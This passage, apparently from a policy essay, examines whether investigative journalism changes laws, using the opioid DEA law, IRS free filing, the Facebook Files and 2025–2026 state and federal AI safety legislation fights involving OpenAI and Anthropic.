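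In October 2017 the Washington Post and the CBS programme *60 Minutes* revealed where the law had come from. Higham and Bernstein (2017) explain in *The drug industry's triumph over the DEA* that Linden Barber, a DEA lawyer, had helped design the agency's crackdown on distributors. He left in 2011 to represent drug companies. Three years later a Justice Department official told a colleague by email that Barber "wrote the Marino bill", meaning an early version introduced by Tom Marino, a Pennsylvania congressman. Barber testified for a later version, and in 2017 he joined Cardinal Health, a distributor that had backed the bill. Industry political committees had given at least $1.5 million to the bill's sponsors and co-sponsors.

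The investigation had some weak points, all of which Higham and Bernstein disclosed. Barber wrote only the early version of the bill, and Senator Orrin Hatch's staff negotiated the final wording with the DEA. Hatch's spokesman said the agency had proposed the new language, and a Justice Department email described it as the best option on offer. The reporters' main source, the former DEA official Joseph Rannazzisi, was consulting for lawyers suing the industry.

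The immediate reaction was strong. The broadcast drew 13.34 million viewers, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ira Rosen on the 60 Minutes Washington Post Opioid Crisis Reporting*. Several members of Congress called on the White House to drop Marino, President Trump's nominee to run national drug policy, according to KBIA (2017). He withdrew two days after the broadcast. Senator Joe Manchin introduced a bill to repeal the law the day after the broadcast, CBS News reported. In November, 44 state attorneys general asked Congress to repeal it, according to i360Gov's *44 state attorneys general want repeal of law that curbed DEA powers*.

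Congress did not change the 2016 definition. Manchin tried again in March 2018 with a bill that would have required only "probable cause" for a suspension, The Washington Times (2018) reported. That October, Congress passed a large opioid law that could have included his change but did not. The law ordered a central database of suspicious orders, as Prevoznik (2020), a DEA official, told a House committee. The 2016 definition was still in force in March 2026, when a federal judge applied it in *Adya LLC v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2026).

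One reason may be that the agency did not clearly ask for anything else. When House members questioned a senior DEA official soon after the broadcast, he did not recommend any specific legislation, according to VTDigger (2017). The law also had defenders who drew more sympathy than drug distributors did. The U.S. Pain Foundation argued that unchecked DEA power could cut patients off from medicine they needed. Senate investigators found in February 2018 that opioid manufacturers had given the foundation about $2.9 million. That is a good reason to be wary of its advice, but people in severe pain do need a reliable supply of medicine.

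After the November 2018 elections, legislators had little reason to fear that supporting the opioid act would hurt them politically. Marino's district re-elected him, and Marsha Blackburn, a leading co-sponsor, won a Senate seat in Tennessee. Claire McCaskill, who had introduced a bill to repeal the act, lost her Senate seat in Missouri. Many other issues influenced these results.

It is also unclear how much repeal would have achieved. Hatch correctly told The Washington Times (2017) that suspension orders had fallen before his bill passed. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) reports 59 orders in fiscal year 2011 and five in 2015. Officials gave several explanations, including a judge's criticism of the DEA's evidence, the end of two large operations in Florida, and a bad relationship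 between DEA investigators and lawyers. The inspectors did not yet have enough data to measure the law's effect.

The 2026 case is also inconclusive. The judge blocked most of a suspension order against a Florida pharmacy, partly because the DEA had closed its investigation four months before acting and never explained how the danger could be imminent after such a delay. However, he cited a 1976 ruling in which a court made the same objection under the old wording. The DEA had also accused the pharmacy of selling drugs four days before it bought them, which would have been a problem under any definition.

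Exposure therefore changed one man's career but left the rule's text intact. This counts against the prediction that proof of a hidden author should usually be enough to change a rule. It also shows why the wording of AI bills deserves attention. Anthropic's confidential draft would have let a court stop a model only if the harm was "imminent", and a company's lawyers could argue for years about whether a dangerous model's harm was imminent.

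### Free tax filing

Most rich countries let many citizens file their taxes online for free. The United States instead made a deal with the software industry in 2002. Under the deal, called Free File, companies would offer free versions of their products to people with lower and middle incomes, and in return the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) promised not to build its own filing system. By 2019, about 70 percent of taxpayers qualified, but only 3 percent of them used it.

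In April 2019, ProPublica's *Congress Is About to Ban the Government From Offering Free Online Tax* revealed that a popular bill on IRS reform would write into law the agency's promise not to offer its own free online tax filing. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and its rival H&R Block had spent a combined $6.6 million on lobbying the previous year, on this and other issues. ProPublica then found that both companies had added code that hid their Free File pages from Google. Customers looking for a free product often ended up paying for one.

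The bill had already passed the House, but it stalled in the Senate, and in June its sponsors dropped the provision. Senator Chuck Grassley said this was necessary to pass the bill. ProPublica's *Congress Scraps Provision to Restrict IRS From Competing With TurboTax* reports that dozens of tax experts had just written to the sponsors citing the reporting. This is fairly good evidence that exposure changed the text. However, earlier attempts to make the deal permanent had failed without a scandal, so the provision might have failed anyway.

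Like the campaigners against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, opponents of the provision had the easier task of stopping a change. The promise itself remained in the IRS's agreement with the companies until December 30, when the agency dropped it and banned the companies from hiding their free products from search engines. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Aims for Improved Free File Program After Pushback* (2019) also linked the new terms to that year's news reports.

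Intuit said it strongly supported the changes, but it had long preferred to deal with such threats quietly. ProPublica's *Inside TurboTax’s 20-Year Fight to Stop Americans From Filing Their Taxes* draws on internal documents in which Intuit called any government effort to simplify filing "encroachment". In a 2007 presentation, Intuit told its board that a decade of such proposals "were stopped", and it later planned to manufacture grassroots support. After the 2019 stories began, chief executive Sasan Goodarzi told staff in a video that Intuit would not fight "publicly because that is exactly what they want us to do", and that it was instead talking to the IRS and members of Congress.

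The new agreement did not restrict advertising, and ProPublica's *TurboTax Is Still Tricking Customers With Tax Prep Ads* found that Intuit still used the word "free" to attract people who ended up paying. In July 2021, Intuit announced that it was leaving Free File, as ProPublica's *TurboTax Maker Intuit Will Leave Free Tax Filing Partnership With IRS* reported. The agreement's ban on hiding free products covered only participating companies, so it no longer applied to Intuit, whose conduct had done the most to prompt it.

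Removing the IRS's promise was more useful in the long run. In 2022 Congress ordered the agency to study free filing, and in 2024 the IRS tested its own service, Direct File, in 12 states. It expanded the service to 25 states the following year. Taxpayers submitted 296,531 accepted returns through it in the 2025 season, about twice as many as the year before, according to Quartz's *The IRS won't offer Direct File for next year's tax season*. Users rated the service highly.

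In November 2025 the IRS told the states that Direct File would not be available for the 2026 season and had no future launch date. Nextgov/FCW's *Direct File won't happen in 2026, IRS tells states* (2025) noted that tax preparation companies and Republicans had both wanted the program ended. By then the service had lost much of its staff, and the agency had put its chief on leave, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS to States* (2025). Money Digest's *The Easy Tax Filing System The IRS Is Getting Rid Of* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there were "better alternatives".

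Low use and high cost were a serious argument against Direct File. About 30 million people qualified for it and it cost over $40 million a year, according to Money. Only about 1 percent of eligible taxpayers used it, at a cost of roughly $135 per return. Much of the cost of building software doesn't rise with the number of users, so the cost per return would probably have fallen as more people joined, but the government ended the service before that could be tested.

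Direct File was easy to end because no law required it. The 2019 reforms had only allowed the IRS to build such a service. Billy Long, a former IRS commissioner, said that Trump's 2025 budget law had "wiped that out", but Johnson & Wales University's *IRS Ends Direct File Program* (2025) explains that the law required a report on replacing Direct File. The administration could then close it without another vote in Congress.

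Industry lobbying doesn't fully explain the reversal, since many Republicans opposed a government-run service on principle. The reversal also didn't return everything to how it was in 2018. ProPublica had helped keep a permanent ban out of federal law, so a future administration could restart Direct File without repealing one. That has some value, but it doesn't help taxpayers who want to file for free in the meantime.

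### One leak in Brussels and Washington

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. According to one presentation, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already reported such issues. The figure also relied on the girls' own accounts, so it couldn't establish that Instagram had caused their problems. But Facebook had kept this research from legislators who were asking about children's mental health. Within two weeks of the first article, the company paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13.

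The series mainly exposed hidden research rather than hidden lobbying, so it is a less direct precedent than the other two cases. It is still useful because US and European legislators learned the same facts at about the same time. Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee in October and to the European Parliament in November.

The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act nine months before the leak. Its draft already required the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it when Haugen arrived. The final text, agreed in April 2022 and adopted that October, added a ban on profiling minors to target them with advertising.

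The main duties in that law predate the leak, so the leak could not have inspired them. It may have helped protect them from amendment, and it gave supporters of the advertising ban a strong example, although members of Parliament had already called for limits on targeted advertising in 2020.

Congress had no comparable bill close to passage. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn (Blackburn had co-sponsored the opioid act) introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. It would have required platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, combined with a children's privacy bill, but House leaders never held a vote and it expired. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. That December a House subcommittee approved a version that dropped the bill's central duty of care and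 would have overridden many state laws. By the end of 2025, more than four years after the leak, Congress had not passed the act.

Industry lobbying was only part of the reason. Civil liberties groups feared that officials would use the bill to make platforms remove lawful material, including information for gay and transgender teenagers, and some House Republicans worried about censorship of conservatives. The technology industry was divided, since Microsoft, Snap and X had endorsed the bill. Culpepper found that divided industries are more vulnerable, but that finding applies less well when the opposition extends well beyond industry.

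The comparison suggests that a leak can do more for a bill that is already written and scheduled than for one that legislators have yet to draft. It can't prove this, because the two systems differ in other important ways. The First Amendment limits what Congress can require of platforms, and most of the companies subject to the European law's strictest rules are American, so European politicians had fewer domestic firms to protect.

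### How exposure fails

A story published after the vote is much less likely to change the law than the same story a week earlier. Both chambers passed the opioid act by unanimous consent, which a single member can block by objecting. Once President Obama had signed it, reformers needed majorities in both chambers and a president's signature to repeal or amend it. The Post filed some of its records requests around the time he signed, and the government had still not fully answered them nearly 18 months later. But in July 2014 Attorney General Eric Holder had warned in a press release that an earlier version would "severely undermine" efforts to keep dangerous drugs out of communities. A reporter who followed up on that release could have made the bill controversial while one objection was still enough to stop it.

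Reporters covering frontier AI may also have to wait until after the vote for emails showing who wrote an amendment. The amendment's text and letters from officials who oppose it are usually available earlier. A plain story published before the vote about what the amendment would do may therefore achieve more than a much better one published after the governor signs the bill.

A scandal with one villain can also end too easily. Marino could give up his nomination in a day without anyone else's agreement, and his critics could claim victory. The definition he had promoted also had Democratic co-sponsors, who had good reason to prefer a story about one Republican. If a newspaper catches Northmoor's lobbyist writing an amendment, its next story should probably be about the legislators who accepted the amendment and whether they still support it.

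Attention usually fades before enforcement begins. The Digital Services Act didn't apply to the largest platforms until August 2023, almost two years after the leak. In May 2024 the Commission opened a case into how Meta, Facebook's parent company, protects minors, and it had not reached a decision by the end of 2025. The case has moved slowly, but the Commission has permanent staff who can keep working on it without press coverage. Any scandal that helped pass Illinois's frontier AI law will likewise have left the news by the time the law's audits begin, and the state will need officials who can read those audits whether or not reporters do.

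A company can also escape a reform by leaving the arrangement the reform covers, as Intuit did. Voluntary AI safety commitments have this weakness, because a developer can withdraw from one it finds inconvenient. A law that applies to every model above a computing threshold is harder to escape, unless the developer can get the threshold raised.

A new government can reverse any reform its predecessor made without passing a law. An office that evaluates frontier models under an executive order is about as vulnerable as Direct File, since a president who dislikes it can close it or let its staff leave. Legislation gives more protection, but a legislature can still underfund an agency. Campaigners who win a reform after a scandal should therefore care about its legal form and budget, which make dull newspaper stories, as well as its wording.

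### What a failed story can still do

Defenders of investigative journalism reply that four or five years is too short a time to judge it. Tobacco companies' internal documents remained useful to lawyers and regulators for decades, and a story that Congress ignores may give a court or a later legislature the facts it needs.

The tax case supports this reply best. Tens of thousands of TurboTax customers brought arbitration claims after ProPublica's 2019 series. In 2022 Intuit agreed to pay customers $141 million in a settlement with all 50 states, though it denied wrongdoing. ProPublica also lists a federal lawsuit over the company's "free" advertising among the effects of its reporting. The customers had lost money because of the practices the series described, so it is plausible that the reporting contributed to these legal actions.

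After the Facebook Files, a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram in November 2021, and 33 states jointly sued Meta two years later. The leak helped start that process, although the states also used their own powers to obtain evidence.

The opioid case is weaker. Three large distributors agreed in 2021 to pay up to $21 billion to settle claims by states and local governments, far more than any fine the DEA had imposed. But hundreds of counties, cities and towns were already suing when the Post published its investigation, as Higham and Bernstein mention. The story can't have caused those lawsuits, though it may have strengthened the plaintiffs' position.

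This defence of journalism needs limits, because anyone who waits long enough will find some later event to credit to a story. A fair test is whether the people who acted later relied on facts they would have lacked without the story. What they won also matters, because a settlement can compensate people and make a company more careful without changing the rule. The opioid distributors' payments left the 2016 definition unchanged.

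Lawsuits will probably help less with frontier AI than they did in these cases. TurboTax customers could prove what they had paid, but nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's audit law. Companies can also lobby for a liability safe harbor, which protects a developer from lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. If Northmoor won one in return for publishing a safety plan, and a reporter later proved that the plan was worthless, injured people might no longer be able to use that evidence in court.

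## AI safety laws in Illinois, California and New York

In February 2026 the Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced a liability safe harbor of the kind that Northmoor might want. The bill, *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have protected a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The harms covered were the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026).

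Most of the protection came from the words "intentionally or recklessly". If a developer carelessly skipped a test and its model then helped someone poison a city's water supply, the victims would probably have had no claim, because carelessness isn't intent and usually isn't recklessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026) that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when its activities are highly dangerous. The bill also had no way to enforce the safety plan that the developer published.

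### OpenAI and the liability shield

On April 9, WIRED reported that OpenAI had testified for the bill, bringing a public fact to a national audience. A Senate subcommittee discussed SB 3444 in an open hearing the same day, and *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". But senators heard nearly 50 bills in two days, and few people outside the state capital would have noticed one of them. Capitol News Illinois supplies hundreds of news outlets, but its long report on the same hearings, *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate* (Schweikert, 2026), mentioned neither SB 3444 nor OpenAI's testimony.

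OpenAI defended the bill at first. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* in Transformer, an AI newsletter funded partly by donors who worry about AI risk. Within about a week, Anthropic had publicly opposed the bill too. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency laws should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

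On May 13, Illinois Senate Democrats announced eight AI bills at a news conference where Cunningham spoke (Schweikert, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*, 2026). One of them, SB 315, required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI endorsed it that day. The same week, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team told senators in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". SB 3444 missed its deadline on May 22 and went back to the Assignments Committee without a vote. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6.

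Niedermeyer also explained the earlier testimony, writing that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and could help align state rules with emerging national standards. The company had been silent about the safe harbor, and "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework".

This is hard to accept. The safe harbor was the bill's main provision, and publishing a safety plan was only a condition for getting it. A company that wanted transparency without the shield could have supported SB 3261, a rival bill that Anthropic preferred. OpenAI may well have left the safe harbor out of its testimony, but it praised the bill's approach in a statement to WIRED after reporters had asked about it.

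### Other explanations for the reversal

SB 3444 may never have had much chance. On April 5, four days before WIRED's story, it had one sponsor and had not moved since February 18, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Experts told Munis a week after the story that the bill was unlikely to pass, so their forecast may already have reflected the story's effect. The bill was also in a better position than a single sponsor suggests, because Cunningham chaired the subcommittee that heard it. Without a vote, it is unknown how many senators would have supported it.

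Voters also disliked the idea. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told WIRED that 90 percent of the Illinois residents his group polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The group was campaigning for stricter rules, and few people would say yes to a question like that. But even if the figure was accurate, public opposition was no threat to OpenAI while hardly anyone knew about the bill, so it is a weak alternative to the press explanation.

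Anthropic's opposition is a more serious alternative explanation. The company had its own lobbyist in Springfield and its own preferred bill, so it would probably have fought the shield without any press coverage. Once Anthropic publicly said developers should be accountable, OpenAI looked like the company asking for special treatment. WIRED was also the first to report Anthropic's position, so the companies' rivalry and the coverage strengthened each other.

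New models were also making legislators nervous. That spring Anthropic had described its Mythos model as too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public, and Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the House, alluded to it in arguing that the dangers were real (WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)). This helps to explain why SB 315 passed so easily, but not why OpenAI made a special effort to disown a different bill.

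The best alternative explanation is a wider change in OpenAI's strategy. In May, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* described how Chris Lehane, the company's top lobbyist, had turned to the states because Congress was deadlocked. Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which similar laws in enough large states give companies something close to a national standard. In the week it endorsed SB 315, OpenAI also made several other moves that were friendly to regulation, including distancing itself from the super PAC Leading the Future. It continued after the Illinois dispute ended, endorsing four California bills in September, including one on independent risk assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, according to Forkast (2026). Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that the company was hiring more people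 to work on state policy.

But a company that had only changed its strategy could have endorsed SB 315 and let SB 3444 miss its deadline. A company answering criticism has a reason to also disavow the shield publicly. Suppose, for illustration, that the two explanations start out equally likely, and that a company would publicly disavow the shield 60 percent of the time if it were answering criticism and 20 percent of the time if it were only changing its strategy. The disavowal then raises the probability that criticism mattered from 50 to 75 percent, since 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Niedermeyer's remark that "some" had misread the company also suggests that criticism mattered, although she didn't say whether she meant journalists, senators or Anthropic.

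So criticism probably pushed OpenAI into disavowing the shield, and WIRED probably made that criticism louder and earlier. This fits Culpepper's prediction that attention has the most effect on previously obscure subjects. It fits less well with the idea that reporters need to prove something hidden, since OpenAI's testimony was embarrassing even though it was public.

### How Illinois got its audits

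OpenAI lost little by disavowing a bill that was already struggling. Its endorsement of SB 315 mattered more, because the bill's supporters had about two weeks to get it through the House. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that three trade groups fought the bill: the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. They argued that audits were premature when there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. A group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Build American AI, the nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, supported the bill only after it had passed, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

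If embarrassment over SB 3444 led OpenAI to accept the audits, that would be a much bigger success for the press, and the timing is consistent with this. In April, Niedermeyer told senators that the company wanted Illinois to join California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks". Neither of those states requires yearly audits, so a wish to match them can't explain why OpenAI supported audits by mid-May. According to Transformer, this appears to have been the first time OpenAI endorsed audits in a state bill.

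The negotiations were private, though, and OpenAI may have accepted audits in exchange for something else. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic took part in months of talks. Senator Mary Edly-Allen had been sponsoring a bill that also required child-protection plans for chatbots and reports of incidents involving children. She switched to SB 315, which had neither requirement, after what she called "recommendations and red lines" emerged in the talks. She didn't say whose red lines they were, but they were presumably not Anthropic's, since it had supported the stricter version.

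Moore published this on May 14, while the House still had time to restore the child-safety terms, but SB 315 became law without them. His story came closer than WIRED's to the theoretical ideal of exposure because it revealed private bargaining before the final vote. However, it appeared in a newsletter for people who follow the statehouse, and it had no villain. If the theories about salience are right, these differences may help explain why WIRED's national story about a public hearing had more effect.

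*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that legislators later amended the bill to clarify the auditors' qualifications and the protection of trade secrets, after hearing from Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. They also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and specified that the bill gives private citizens no new right to sue. That last change is much milder than SB 3444's shield because it doesn't take away claims people already have under ordinary law.

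Didech kept the audits despite the trade groups' objections because his colleagues' research convinced him that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a news story protected the clause. Legislators who wanted audits, campaigners who had supported the bill since February, and a split among the companies are enough to explain why it survived.

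### Audits lost in California and New York

Supporters of audits had already failed in California. The state's SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and allowed the attorney general to sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after what Brice (2024) calls an intense lobbying campaign. Companies and investors made most of their case in public, arguing that the bill would damage innovation, so reporters had little to expose. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. The bill's successor, SB 53, at one point included audits starting in 2030, but the version Newsom signed in September 2025 did not.

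New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also lost its audits, though accounts differ on when. Transformer reports that industry opposition got them removed from the original bill. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says that the legislature passed them and that they were dropped during months of negotiation afterwards. WTTW News reports that New York still requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough. But two law firms, Crowell & Moring in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) and Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), find no equivalent to Illinois's audit requirement in New York or California. The law firms are the safer guide because they have to advise developers on compliance.

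New York's RAISE Act was weakened further after the legislature passed it in June 2025. A New York governor can take months over a bill and can agree to sign it only if legislators promise to amend it the next year. This gives lobbyists a second chance to change the bill, with one official to persuade and no hearings. The June version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December dropped this ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the New York act as "overhauled", and the act's new framework is close to California's.

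The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against corporate influence, says that OpenAI's input helped water down both states' bills. OpenAI describes the same work as collaboration with lawmakers to pass safety frameworks and penalties. Both descriptions could be true, because OpenAI wanted the laws to match, and the easiest way to make New York's law match California's was to remove any provisions that California's didn't have.

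Some of the reporting came out before Hochul signed the bill. In December, journalists revealed that she had proposed replacing almost all of its text with language from SB 53. The final deal was slightly stronger than her proposal. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an office to oversee developers. The coverage may have helped the bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, win those concessions, but they were already bargaining for them and had their own reasons to hold out. The Verge did not describe an advertising campaign against the bill by a group of technology companies and universities until after Hochul had signed it.

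Reporters could have done the most good between June and early December, when there was no vote to cover and the governor's staff were hearing from companies in private. In September, they could have asked in print which clauses Hochul intended to keep, without needing a leaked document. Voters who might have thought the bill was finished would have learned that it could still change.

### A child-safety coalition in California

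In April 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that child-safety groups had joined the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition without knowing that OpenAI was funding it, so they could not judge whose campaign they were supporting. Some groups left. This is a clear case of journalists exposing industry funding, and the coalition is the closest parallel in state AI politics to the flame-retardant makers' front group. Legislators trust child-safety groups on chatbots for much the same reason they trusted a burn surgeon on furniture fires.

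The deception was narrower than the chemical companies'. Citizens for Fire Safety had only manufacturers as members, while the California groups were real and had their own reasons to want protection for children. OpenAI's interest in the subject was also public. In January it had joined the advocacy group Common Sense Media in backing a state ballot measure on children's use of AI, and had promised to pay for the campaign. A diligent reader of the news could have guessed where the coalition's money came from, but the coalition should have told the groups it recruited.

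The backers later dropped the ballot measure and sought legislation instead. That alone isn't evidence that the story hurt them, because backers can use a ballot measure to bargain even if it never reaches voters, as Mactaggart did in 2018. SB 1119, a bill on child safety and parental controls, had passed the legislature and was awaiting Newsom's decision when OpenAI endorsed it on September 9.

No legislator or campaigner appears to have connected any clause of SB 1119 with the Standard's story. Lawsuits are a more obvious cause of the legislature's interest. Wisor told the Illinois hearing that by April at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide. Groups did leave the coalition quickly, but that was their own decision. OpenAI could still lobby for the same policies, though doing so under its own name would be a modest improvement.

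Even a large effect on SB 1119 would not have changed frontier safety law. In Illinois, negotiators could even drop the child-safety terms in exchange for concessions.

### Subpoenas to SB 53's supporters

In the summer of 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. It did so as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, who was suing the company over its plan to become a more conventional business. One subpoena went to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that had helped write and promote SB 53. Calvin said the company demanded his private messages about the bill.

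The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in early September, but the story became national news only in October, when Calvin described a sheriff's deputy coming to his door during dinner. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had supported Musk in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. That would justify questions about Musk's money, but it is a weaker justification for requesting correspondence about a state bill unrelated to Musk's lawsuit.

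Newsom had already signed SB 53 before the wider coverage in October, so that coverage could not have changed its text. The September story was early enough to do so, but there is no sign that it changed a vote or a clause. If the subpoenas did intimidate any groups, those groups would have stayed quiet, which makes them very hard to count. The publicity did embarrass OpenAI internally. Joshua Achiam, who led its work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

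It may also have made Calvin a more prominent critic. When Politico asked for his view in May 2026 for an article on OpenAI's state strategy, he said he was pleasantly surprised by the company's support for SB 315. His praise carries more weight than an ally's would because OpenAI had subpoenaed him.

### Results at the four levels

| Case | Conduct | Text | Enforcement | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
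| Illinois: SB 3444 and SB 315 | Probable effect: OpenAI disavowed the shield | Weak evidence: the shield died without a vote, and the audits had other backers | Too early, as audits begin in 2028 | Too early |
| New York: RAISE Act | None shown | Possibly a few terms saved | Too early, as duties begin in 2027 | Too early |
| California: child-safety coalition | Some groups left, but OpenAI kept lobbying | None shown in SB 1119 | None shown | None shown |
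| California: subpoenas | Embarrassment, but no known retreat | None shown in SB 53 | None shown | None shown |

California is the only one of the three states that can already enforce its law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The following month the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed, accused the company of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI disagreed, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous. Anyone could check the accusation against the framework, because SB 53 required OpenAI to publish and follow it. Laws that require such disclosures give reporters and watchdogs documents they can use to check companies' conduct after the laws pass.

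Illinois will require developers to publish a high-level summary of each audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring, and to give the full report to the attorney general or the emergency management agency on request. But the auditor only has to check whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework says that the company "may" consult outside experts, the company can pass the audit without consulting any. Wisor wants future laws to have outside evaluators judge the risk itself.

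In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's view of where state regulation should stop. He supports independent audits but warns states against "mission creep", by which he means national security decisions and highly technical reviews that he thinks federal experts should handle. That is a sensible argument, since Illinois has few people who can evaluate a frontier model. It also means that OpenAI supports a strong state law but wants to limit what later ones cover.

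The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The guidance would be nonbinding and have no deadline. Companies would have strong reason to offer help with the drafting, and much of it would be useful. In 2027, a reporter could request the drafts and the companies' comments. The resulting story might affect the audits more than another story about SB 3444 would, though far fewer people would read it.

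## Federal AI policy and the 2026 elections

Congress could override the safety laws in Illinois, California and New York at any time. Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them through a budget bill, a defence bill and an executive order. Reporters covered each attempt before the final decision, so these fights are a good test of whether early coverage changes the text of a bill or order.

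### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2025 a House committee published a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. It was a small part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed 11 days later by 215 votes to 214. The text was public and some reporters had covered it, but Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose vote could have stopped the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

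The Senate took longer, which gave opponents time to organise. Forty state attorneys general asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors later did the same. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass it. Senator Ted Cruz offered Marsha Blackburn a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and musicians' voices. She accepted, then backed out a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

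That margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters of the moratorium, including Cruz, also voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Publicity probably helped defeat the moratorium by giving governors and attorneys general time to object. Exposure of the lobbying seems to have mattered less. State officials had their own reasons to protect their powers, and they argued mostly about children and states' rights, not about who had lobbied for the clause.

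### Two leaked executive orders

In November 2025 House leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On November 19 reporters obtained a draft executive order with the same aim. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the draft relied on pressuring states. Under it, the Justice Department would create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department would list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

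Trump did not sign the order until December 11, so opponents had three weeks to use the leak. Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida objected, and 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress against preemption. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. Unlike the leaked draft, the signed order did not criticise California's SB 53 by name, and it said that the federal law the White House planned to propose should not override state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure or states' own use of AI. The order kept the task force, the list and the threat to broadband money.

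The new exceptions addressed critics' complaints, which is some evidence that exposure changed the text. But Trump had publicly promised to protect children the day before the leak, so the child-safety exception may have been coming anyway. The exceptions also limited only what the White House would ask Congress for, so the Justice Department could still sue a state over a child-safety law.

Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia publicly defied the White House, attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate, and won.

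The order that leaked in May 2026 was about frontier models themselves. According to Transformer, Trump pulled it at the last minute and Politico obtained the unsigned draft. The draft included a voluntary process for developers to show the government new models before release, and language on a 90-day review. Trump's advisers disagreed on how much to regulate. His former AI adviser David Sacks wanted little or no regulation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on the most advanced models, and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles favoured the voluntary preview.

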